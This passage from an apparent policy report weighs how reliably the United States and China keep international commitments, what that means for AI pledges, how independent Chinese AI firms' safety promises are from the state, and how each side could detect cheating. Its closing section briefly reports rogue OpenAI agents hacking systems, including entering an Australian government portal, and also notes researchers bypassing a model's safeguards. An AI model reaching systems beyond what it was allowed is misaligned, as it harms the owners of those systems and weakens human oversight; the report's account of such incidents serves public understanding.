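| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Likely | No | Mostly kept, with doubts |
| Nuclear testing | Yes | No | Damage to reputation | No | Disputed |

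Exact terms are not enough to make China keep a commitment. Phase One had the most exact terms of all, and China still fell short on the purchases it had promised, though the terms were clear enough that there is no real argument about the breach. An outside judge isn't enough either, since China ignored the 2016 tribunal, which was as independent as the WTO's judges. Losing a WTO case leads to tariffs that hurt Chinese exporters, whereas China lost some goodwill by ignoring the tribunal but kept the islands it held.

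The threat of a painful reaction better explains why China kept some promises. The cyber agreement is the clearest example, because Chinese behaviour seems to have changed as the threat did. Beijing's idea of its core interests better explains why it broke others. It seems to count a place as core when the Communist Party feels its rule, its military position or its standing with the Chinese public is at stake there, and it has accepted severe consequences over such places. The land borders show that it does not treat all territory this way.

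Nine cases can show only a loose pattern. Most are famous disputes, so they make China's record look worse than it would if we also counted the promises it kept without attracting attention.

Beijing also avoids many promises it does not want to keep. It has consistently rejected talks on three-way cuts in nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen summit did not change that, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Yeaw complains that China's arsenal has grown from roughly 200 warheads to more than 600, but this is not cheating, because China never signed a limit on warheads.

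China also broke its best-known promises in the open. It built on the Spratlys in view of satellites, published the Hong Kong security law and announced that it would ignore the tribunal, each time denying that it was breaking its word. It hid the cyber thefts and, if the American accounts are correct, the nuclear test and the biological weapons programme. The record cannot rule out other secret breaches, because successful ones would not appear in it. Still, it supports the fear that Beijing will reinterpret an AI pledge more than the fear that it will run a large secret programme like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

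### What this implies for AI pledges

By these tests, the Shenzhen pledge on military AI is weak. Like the Spratly statement, it is spoken and vague, and each side can interpret it in its own way. It also concerns the armed forces, which are central to the party's hold on power. If Chinese commanders come to believe that autonomous weapons would decide a war over Taiwan, the pledge will probably not stop them.

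China is more likely to keep the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, even though that pledge also has no one to judge compliance and no penalty for breaking it. The pledge is written and fairly narrow, and the Communist Party, which insists on commanding the army, has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* reports that China repeated in a white paper of November 2025, a year after Lima and under a new US president, that it was "essential to ensure that human beings take the ultimate responsibility".

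The best precedent for the incident channel is a dispute over a missile test in July 2026, when China fired a nuclear-capable missile from a submarine into the Pacific. An American official said that some affected countries got no warning and the rest had "only two hours' notice at best", as reported in Bloomberg's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). China insisted that it had given proper notice, and its foreign ministry called the complaint politically motivated, according to People's Daily's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). Washington and Beijing had never agreed how many hours' notice was enough. An AI incident channel with no deadline is likely to produce the same argument over whether late or vague messages count as warnings.

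A limit on training advanced models would be a much harder promise to secure. Beijing regards AI as vital to its security and economy, so it might treat such a limit as a core interest and ignore even a fair judge's ruling. Washington would need a penalty that China fears, and the obvious one is cutting off advanced chips. But the United States already restricts those chips, and the more it withholds before an agreement, the less it can threaten to withhold if China breaks one. It could instead offer to relax some restrictions for as long as China complied, which would give Beijing something to lose.

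## How well has the United States kept its own?

The United States has few known secret breaches on its record, but it has left several agreements that an earlier president joined. It left them publicly and often gave legal notice. China can see such withdrawals but can do little to prevent them.

### Leaving in the open

| Agreement | Joined | Left | Notice given | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
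| ABM Treaty, limiting missile defences | 1972 | June 2002 | Six months | Missile threats from smaller states |
| INF Treaty, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988 | August 2019 | Six months | Russian violations |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 2016 | November 2020, and again in January 2026 | One year each time | Cost to the American economy |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | May 2018 | None | The deal was too weak |

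The first three exits were lawful. The ABM and INF treaties both let a party leave after six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" at risk, and each party could judge that for itself.

Leaving the ABM Treaty reflects worse on American good faith than leaving the INF Treaty. Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when President George W. Bush withdrew, and it responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Washington and its NATO allies said Russia was violating the INF Treaty, and it is hardly a betrayal to leave a treaty that the other party is breaking.

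Trump justified leaving the INF Treaty partly by pointing to China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned type. In 2024 the US Army placed a launcher that the treaty would have forbidden in the northern Philippines, within range of the Chinese coast.

The Iran deal is the most damaging case. Iran had agreed with the United States, China and four other powers to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. United Nations inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump withdrew the United States anyway, complaining that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. The State Department had told Congress in 2015 that the deal consisted of political commitments, so in the American view, withdrawing broke no treaty. Iran argued that the withdrawal violated the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal.

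Inspectors could not protect Iran from this. Iran had shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and filled a reactor core with concrete, while the United States could restore its sanctions within months. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages. China would run a similar risk if it gave up something hard to rebuild, such as a large stock of chips, in return for export licences that Washington could cancel in a day.

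### Tariffs and Taiwan

Trade judges have found the United States in breach of binding rules in cases that China brought. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled against Trump's extra tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods and recommended that Washington bring them into line with WTO rules, according to Dawn's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020). Washington had argued that China was stealing American technology and that the tariffs therefore protected public morals. The panel was not convinced that the taxed goods had benefited from the alleged theft, according to JURIST's *WTO finds US tariffs on China inconsistent with treaty obligations* (2020).

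The United States kept the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing to the WTO's defunct appeals court. An April 2026 copy of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China*, still listed the dispute as "Pending". President Biden kept the tariffs and raised some, so a change of party did not help China here.

In January 2026, a WTO panel ruled against American tax credits that favoured clean energy equipment made in the United States. The panel wanted the credits withdrawn by 1 October, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) reports that the United States appealed on 24 February, again to a court that could not hear the case.

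China has not behaved much better in this area. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes a ruling that China's retaliation against American steel and aluminium tariffs also broke the rules, after the United States had lost four cases over those tariffs. Like the United States, China appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions and so cannot hear the case.

The United States used to obey more World Trade Organization rulings. President George W. Bush lifted his steel tariffs in December 2003 after one such ruling, when the European Union was ready to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports. The United States, like China, seems to comply more readily when a breach would be expensive.

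Beijing probably cares more about Taiwan than about any of these cases. In a joint communiqué of 1982, the United States said it "intends gradually to reduce" its arms sales to the island. President Ronald Reagan wrote in a secret memorandum that the reduction depended on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, and in 1992 Washington sold Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft. American officials can say that they stated only an intention, which is also the best defence of Xi's remark about the Spratlys. CGTN's *China urges US to honor leaders' consensus* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry was still urging Washington to "honor its commitments and statements" on Taiwan in May 2026, a week after Trump's visit to Beijing.

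The American record includes at least one awkward secret project. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. Officials called the work defensive and said the model lacked essential parts, but the Biological Weapons Convention makes no exception for defensive work on weapons. The project was tiny compared with the Soviet programme. Washington had also left it out of its yearly declarations under the convention, the kind of omission American officials criticise China for.

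### Promises that depend on elections

The Senate has not approved a major arms control treaty since 2010. Presidents make most international commitments as *executive agreements*, which can bind the country under international law without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Such an agreement does not expire when a president leaves office, but a successor can usually end it without asking Congress. A political pledge is even easier to drop. In March 2015, while Barack Obama was negotiating a deal with Iran, 47 Republican senators wrote to the country's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

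Even Senate approval gives a treaty limited protection. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and later presidents withdrew from both without asking it. Beijing once benefited from the president's power to do this. To recognise the People's Republic, President Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him.

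Congress can make it harder for a president to leave an international commitment. Since the end of 2023, a president has needed either an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate to withdraw from NATO. No AI pledge has comparable protection. The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons comes closest, because Congress included a statement of policy in the defence law of December 2024 that AI should not compromise human control over carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The statement is weaker than a ban, but it stays in the law when the presidency changes hands.

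American rules for AI companies have changed just as quickly. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese state-linked account made safety rules for American companies a condition of substantive talks, and also wanted disclosure and audit rules. Biden's order would have met part of that demand. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

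American policy on chip exports has changed direction too. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier restrictions. It allowed them again that summer, and in December it said it would permit sales of a more powerful chip. If the United States promised to relax export controls for as long as China kept an AI agreement, China would therefore have reason to doubt both that the United States would keep the promise and that the controls would last without an agreement.

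### Is a slowdown meant to keep China behind?

Beijing also distrusts American motives, as its reactions to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 show. Amodei called for both a slowdown and continued chip restrictions, and warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

In response to the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but he did not say in the quoted remarks that a slowdown would preserve an American lead (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). The commerce ministry came closer to that claim, taking the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

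Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026), a Brazilian report, quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that accused Amodei of seeking to contain Chinese AI and sustain Washington's dominance.

It is less clear what Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, meant. In an article published the day after Amodei's essay, he wrote that certain nations use national security as a pretext for limiting other countries' access to advanced equipment, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026). The Insider, a Russian outlet summarising a Washington Post report, says he directly linked the slowdown proposal to export controls, but Exame says his article never mentions the proposal. Exame is probably right, since the passages both outlets describe are about technology controls, and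 Chen may well have written his article before Amodei's essay came out.

Stan points out that the commerce ministry treated one executive's personal essay as White House policy. Trump actually rejected calls for a slowdown, calling them part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Each government suspected that a slowdown would help the other.

But the complaint has some basis in official American policy. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China. Amodei evidently fears AI sincerely and also wants to stay ahead of China. Chinese officials could believe he is sincere and still conclude that a joint slowdown on his terms would leave them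 second.

Chinese state media also claim that the controls are failing. Global Times' *Will US export controls 'slow down' China's AI development?* argues that Chinese models have substantially narrowed the gap since 2022. This is compatible with the complaint about a slowdown, because a country that believes it is catching up has the most to lose from freezing the race.

The American rule of 16 November 2026 made matters worse. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule also aims to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that without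 the rule such rentals would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

China's commerce ministry said the US rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors departed from the "important consensus" between Xi and Trump, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials had already complained that Chinese rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than expected. It is hard to judge whether Washington broke a promise, because the bargain was tacit and no text shows which side departed from it first.

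Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen after the rule came out, so export controls haven't stopped Beijing from talking. But they do make it harder for Beijing to accept limits on its own models, because it would be adding voluntary limits to the ones Washington already imposes. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in The Korea Times what safety cooperation would look like while the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power, and neither government has publicly answered that question.

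### Does a record predict conduct?

Political scientists disagree about how much governments learn from each other's broken promises. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged British and French threats before the Second World War, and how British and American leaders judged Soviet threats during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders mostly considered whether the opponent had the power to act and enough at stake to do it, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. For example, Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, but Western officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

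Press studied threats, which are tested in crises lasting days or weeks, while a pledge has to survive years of temptation. There is also evidence against him on threats. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They argue that leaders partly infer an opponent's interests from its past behaviour, so a leader who talks only about interests may still be relying on that behaviour.

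In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones argue that a state has several reputations, each attached to a type of agreement. When it breaks an agreement, others should lower their trust mainly in agreements that it values no more than the broken one and that similar pressures could make burdensome to keep. A government that cheats on fishing quotas to please its fishermen, for example, reveals little about whether it will honour a military alliance. Their argument is mainly theoretical, but it explains why countries keep signing agreements with governments that have broken others.

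The aftermath of the Iran deal suggests that a country with a bad record can still make agreements, but that other countries will demand more from it, especially the one it hurt last time. China signed the Phase One trade deal with Trump less than two years after he left the Iran deal. But when Biden tried to revive the Iran deal, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden could not give one, and the talks failed, though other disputes contributed.

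If Downs and Jones are right, most of either country's record is weak evidence of how it would treat an AI pledge. That applies to the Paris Agreement and to China's unmet commitment to buy American exports. The most relevant American cases are the ABM Treaty, which Washington left because it wanted freedom to develop a military technology, and the chip rules, which come from the same contest over AI. The most relevant Chinese cases are the Spratly statement and, if the accusation is true, the nuclear test of 2020. None of these cases is encouraging, but there are very few, and different leaders made some of the decisions.

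The record should therefore somewhat change an estimate based on each side's present interests, but not replace it. Suppose a Chinese official thinks, from American interests alone, that Washington is 60 percent likely to keep the Shenzhen pledge through the end of Trump's term. The American record might reasonably lower that to about 50 percent, though both numbers are guesses. It should affect his estimate for the years after January 2029 much more, since the next president will have made no such promise.

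## Are Chinese AI companies' safety commitments independent of the state?

Any government pledge about advanced AI models depends on the companies that build them, and many of those companies have made their own safety promises. In China, these promises are hard to separate from the government's. A state institute organised most of the companies' promises, and the Communist Party has several ways to tell private companies what to do. If the promises were independent, they would give an American worried about Chinese cheating a second safeguard, because both the government and the company would have to break their word.

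### What the companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), as well as state-owned China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. The alliance is nominally an industry body, but *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that China's industry ministry guides it and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments.

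The signatories promised to put someone in charge of safety, to attack their own models before release to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*), to protect data and infrastructure, to tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and to study the risks of newer systems such as agents. Each company chooses its own "realistic safety risk baselines", and none promised to withhold a model that failed a test. The text names industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as areas for testing, but not weapons or hacking. A company could run some tests, release a dangerous model anyway and still arguably keep its word.

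Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. MLex (2025) reports that they promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, though others, including MiniMax, had joined by February 2025. Singer suggests that the Chinese version may have played down such red lines because Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its crackdown on technology companies.

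CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) updated the December text the following July. CnAISDA is a government-backed network of Chinese research institutes with no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The new version adds promises to guard against misuse in "high-risk scenarios" and to cooperate internationally, but it still has no red lines. Five companies signed this version but not the first, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). It is unclear whether DeepSeek signed the new version, because AI Frontiers says it was absent but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it as a signatory.

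The strictest Chinese document is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Under this framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards. If a model crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend its development or release until the risk is under control. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports its tests of 18 Chinese, American and French models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

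Those results are old by AI standards. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own monitoring platform, according to its *AI Safety in China*. The laboratory also cannot require other developers to adopt the framework, which it offered as an example for them to follow.

### What they have published since

CAICT said in July 2025 that it would follow up the commitments through disclosure and testing. DeepSeek and other signatories reportedly gave their own accounts that month of how they had carried out the first version. A more independent check is the index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The panel was not purely Western, as it included Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's leaders.

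| Company | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments | Evidence made public | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | Signed | No safety framework; answers to the index's survey; safety disclosures in its stock market listing | D− |
| Alibaba | Signed | Not a first signatory | No safety framework; some results on its models' misbehaviour | D− |
| DeepSeek | Signed | Not a first signatory | No safety framework; tests for hacking and self-replication, which it reportedly ran but did not publish | F |
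| MiniMax | Signed | Signed later | Safety disclosures in its stock market listing | Not graded |

The Future of Life Institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. One criticism was that leaving everything to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

The public record is slowly improving. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* notes that Z.ai and MiniMax had to discuss safety when they sold shares to the public, which gave outsiders new information about both companies. CAICT has also tested models from some of the companies whose promises it organised. Zhang and colleagues report that it rated two of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team as high risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the finding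 more harshly, saying that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. CAICT was inviting companies to register for further assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These tests are a real check on the companies, though not on the state, since CAICT is part of it.

### How the party and the state can direct a company

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the company to accommodate it. In a state-owned company such as China Mobile, the party committee discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In a private company, its formal job is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law, and outsiders rarely learn how much influence it has. One public sign of this influence came in April 2018,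 after regulators closed an app owned by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for vulgar content. ByteDance's founder apologised publicly and promised, among other things, to strengthen party work inside the company.

State shareholdings can be small but come with unusual rights. In 2021 a company linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said the stake has no effect on its business outside China. Other stakes are closer to ordinary investment. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, researchers from Tsinghua University, a state institution, founded Zhipu in 2019. City investment funds later put money into the company. DeepSeek was funded by its founder's hedge fund, so the state had much less influence over it as an investor.

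Registration gives the state a more direct veto. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register a generative model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values". Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* says that the regulator is directly under the party's Propaganda Department and that the party's idea of safety makes up a substantial part of the tests. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse to help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, so the army or a spy agency could commission an unregistered model.

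The National Intelligence Law of 2017 worries foreign governments most. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand such help. Chinese companies and some lawyers argue that these articles don't authorise every demand, since another article requires agencies to respect people's rights. That may be the correct reading of the law, but a company that received an improper demand could not challenge it in an independent court.

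American companies also receive secret orders. Yahoo challenged one issued under surveillance law and lost in 2008. The court's proceedings were secret at the time, but Yahoo got a hearing before judges who could have ruled against the government.

The state is also a large customer. Li (2025) reports in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* that Sinopec, PetroChina and four other state-owned energy groups had installed DeepSeek's models by February 2025. This probably gave the government less leverage than it seems, because the groups ran the models privately and DeepSeek publishes them for anyone to use. A threat to stop buying would hurt Z.ai more, since it sells mainly to businesses.

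### Why control could help or harm

An American sceptic can argue that these powers make the companies' promises worthless as a safeguard beyond the state's own pledge. If Beijing wanted a laboratory to break that pledge, the laboratory's safety commitments would not stop it, and the intelligence law could oblige the staff to keep quiet.

The same powers could reassure an American who thinks Beijing wants to keep a pledge. Chinese officials could enforce it by refusing to register a model, calling in the party secretary or threatening a state contract, without needing a new law from a divided legislature. Singer points out that the industry alliance drew up a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The December 2024 commitments could also become the basis for binding rules.

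An example with made-up numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose tightly controlled companies keep a pledge 95 percent of the time when their government wants it kept and 10 percent of the time when their government wants it broken, while more independent companies keep it 75 percent and 40 percent of the time. If there is a 90 percent chance that the government wants the pledge kept, the controlled companies are more likely to keep it, by about 87 percent to 72 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, the independent companies are more likely to keep it, by about 51 percent to 36 percent. At 60 percent, both kinds of company are equally likely to keep it.

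So state control should reassure only those who already think the government is probably sincere. It is easier to believe the government is sincere about the Lima pledge than about a limit on training advanced models, because the party has its own reasons to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions.

### Do Chinese companies ever disobey?

Both arguments assume that Chinese companies obey the state. The best-known counterexample is the ride-hailing company Didi, which sold shares in New York in June 2021 even though China's internet regulator had reportedly suggested waiting. Within days the regulator removed Didi's app from Chinese app stores. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. A large company could evidently ignore the regulator's suggestion, but the penalties were so heavy that few others are likely to try.

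Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, tried to leave China. It moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, but Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the sale. In August 2026 some of its former investors bought it back, according to Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026).

Other companies comply before anyone has to punish them. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* describes how both companies moved to close their customisable AI agents, a popular feature, before new rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. ByteDance also planned to make the related data unrecoverable from October. Beijing could probably enforce a clear ban on a public AI service easily.

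The Chinese government has been less successful in getting companies to use Chinese chips. Press reports in 2025 said that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek went back to American ones after technical problems. Other companies have rented Nvidia chips abroad, a practice Washington complains about, even though Beijing's declared aim is self-reliance. As far as outsiders know, these companies were not defying an order. They had a strong commercial reason to use better chips, and the government also wanted good models. When the government's aims conflict like this, companies have room to choose.

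The same conflict may explain the companies' poor record on safety commitments. China has the power to make Z.ai or DeepSeek publish a safety framework, since it already makes them submit models for review, but it has not done so. AI Frontiers judges that Chinese policy puts frontier safety second to development and economic growth, and says that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments has fulfilled them. The companies' failure to publish is therefore poor evidence that they are independent of the state, because the state has not asked them to take the commitments seriously.

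A recent case is GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that is good at finding software flaws. Z.ai usually publishes its models' trained parameters, or *weights*, but it held back GLM-5.3's because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source software for bugs, and admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were out. The commitments were meant to encourage companies to delay products for safety reasons, as Z.ai did here.

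But outsiders don't know whose idea Z.ai's delay was. A month earlier, Beijing was already considering limits on exporting advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Z.ai may have acted out of caution, on an official's advice, or in the hope of avoiding a rule. A foreign government would have the same difficulty interpreting any good behaviour by a Chinese laboratory, because it could not tell whether the behaviour would continue if Beijing changed its mind.

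### American companies are freer to keep promises, and to drop them

American companies can refuse their government in public. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic turned down a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. No comparable refusal by a Chinese AI company is publicly known. Anthropic's refusal suggests that an American president who wanted to break a pledge on military AI could not count on every company's help, which is some reassurance to Beijing. But the president could still turn to a rival company, and several have been seeking defence work.

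The same freedom lets companies abandon promises. Anthropic had committed in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to consider pausing, which depends partly on what its competitors are doing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

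Anthropic had a reason, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But Beijing can still draw an uncomfortable conclusion from the fact that Anthropic, which had the best safety grade in the index (a C+), dropped its most important promise without asking any government.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a slowdown if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify, but none offered to go first. American restraint now depends partly on Chinese restraint, so doubts about Chinese companies' promises matter more.

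American governments have also sought promises from companies. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen companies, which said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects took effect, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

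The American accord looks a lot like the Chinese commitments in form. The government brought the companies together, and they signed a voluntary text with no penalties. The outside auditor is an improvement on the Chinese version if companies choose auditors willing to embarrass them. But the Chinese government has turned voluntary pledges into regulations before, while Trump has opposed most regulation of AI companies.

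The US government, however, can evidently stop a release within days when it sees a threat to national security. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, days after their release. RANE says the decision followed a report that researchers had bypassed Mythos 5's safeguards. The government later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model. But it has no routine procedure like China's registration system, through which it could hold every company to the same standard before release.

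Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a company that breaks its own framework may also be breaking the law. The company still decides how strict its framework is.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that China likewise require its leading developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain frameworks that set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Beijing could add these requirements to the review that companies already have to pass. The companies' commitments would then no longer even appear independent of the state, but foreign governments would know whom to blame when a company broke one.

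## Could either side see the other cheating?

Washington and Beijing already watch each other's AI work without any agreement, through the press, spies, satellites and tests of released models. American politics and business are far more open than China's, but Chinese companies publish more of their best models. Closer checks, such as counting the chips in a data centre, need the other government's permission, and granting it may expose military and commercial secrets.

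### What each side can see now

| | What Beijing can see in the United States | What Washington can see in China | Better view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Speeches, leaks, hearings, lawsuits | Official statements, few leaks from the top | Beijing |
| Military use | Published budgets and policies, but not secret programmes | Some purchase notices and weapons displays | Beijing |
| Chips | Sales that companies report to investors | Legal exports; only estimates of smuggled and Chinese-made chips | Beijing, slightly |
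| Data centres | Permits, company announcements, satellite images | Mostly satellite images, some company announcements | Beijing |
| Training runs | Partial accounts in safety reports, after the fact | Technical papers published with some models | Neither |
| Released models | Mostly closed, with access restricted in China | Often free to download and test | Washington |
| Unreleased models | Occasional disclosures and leaks | Almost nothing | Beijing, slightly |

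If US officials considered breaking a pledge, they would probably argue about it partly in public. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that seventeen Democratic senators published a letter before the September summit asking Trump to seek an agreement with technical ways to check compliance. The senators also admitted not knowing how consistently China applied its own rules on testing AI. The same month Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race toward self-improving AI. China's leaders do not publish their debates, and a Chinese engineer who spoke that freely would risk much more than losing a job.

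Openness can also cause confusion. Chinese officials hear so many American views that they may mistake one for official policy, as China's commerce ministry did with Amodei's essay.

Washington can inspect the other side's released models more easily than Beijing can. Its analysts can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight Chinese model and test it for months without the developer knowing. Anyone could try the Chinese model Kimi K3, so outsiders ranked it as soon as it came out in July 2026. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken first place on a public coding leaderboard for the first time.

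Chinese officials cannot examine the strongest American models as closely. They can only send questions to a company's service, and the Associated Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China. Otherwise they depend on what the companies write about their own models.

Washington's advantage in testing the other side's models may not last. Z.ai has already withheld the weights of one model that was good at hacking, and Beijing has considered limiting exports of other models. Even now, testing a released model can't show whether the Chinese army uses it or whether its developer is holding back a better one.

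### What the 2026 incidents say about American openness

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, counts it among the hacks by rogue OpenAI agents that increased public fear of AI. Chinese officials would not have learned of it from American newspapers that summer, because OpenAI itself did not know for about two months. In July, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

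These were accidents rather than broken pledges, but inspectors who relied on company reports would face the same delays. Disclosure laws can shorten the delay between August and September, but only better monitoring inside the company can shorten the delay between June and August.

American disclosure laws are also narrower than they sound. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it injures or kills someone, so the Australian case might not have qualified. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

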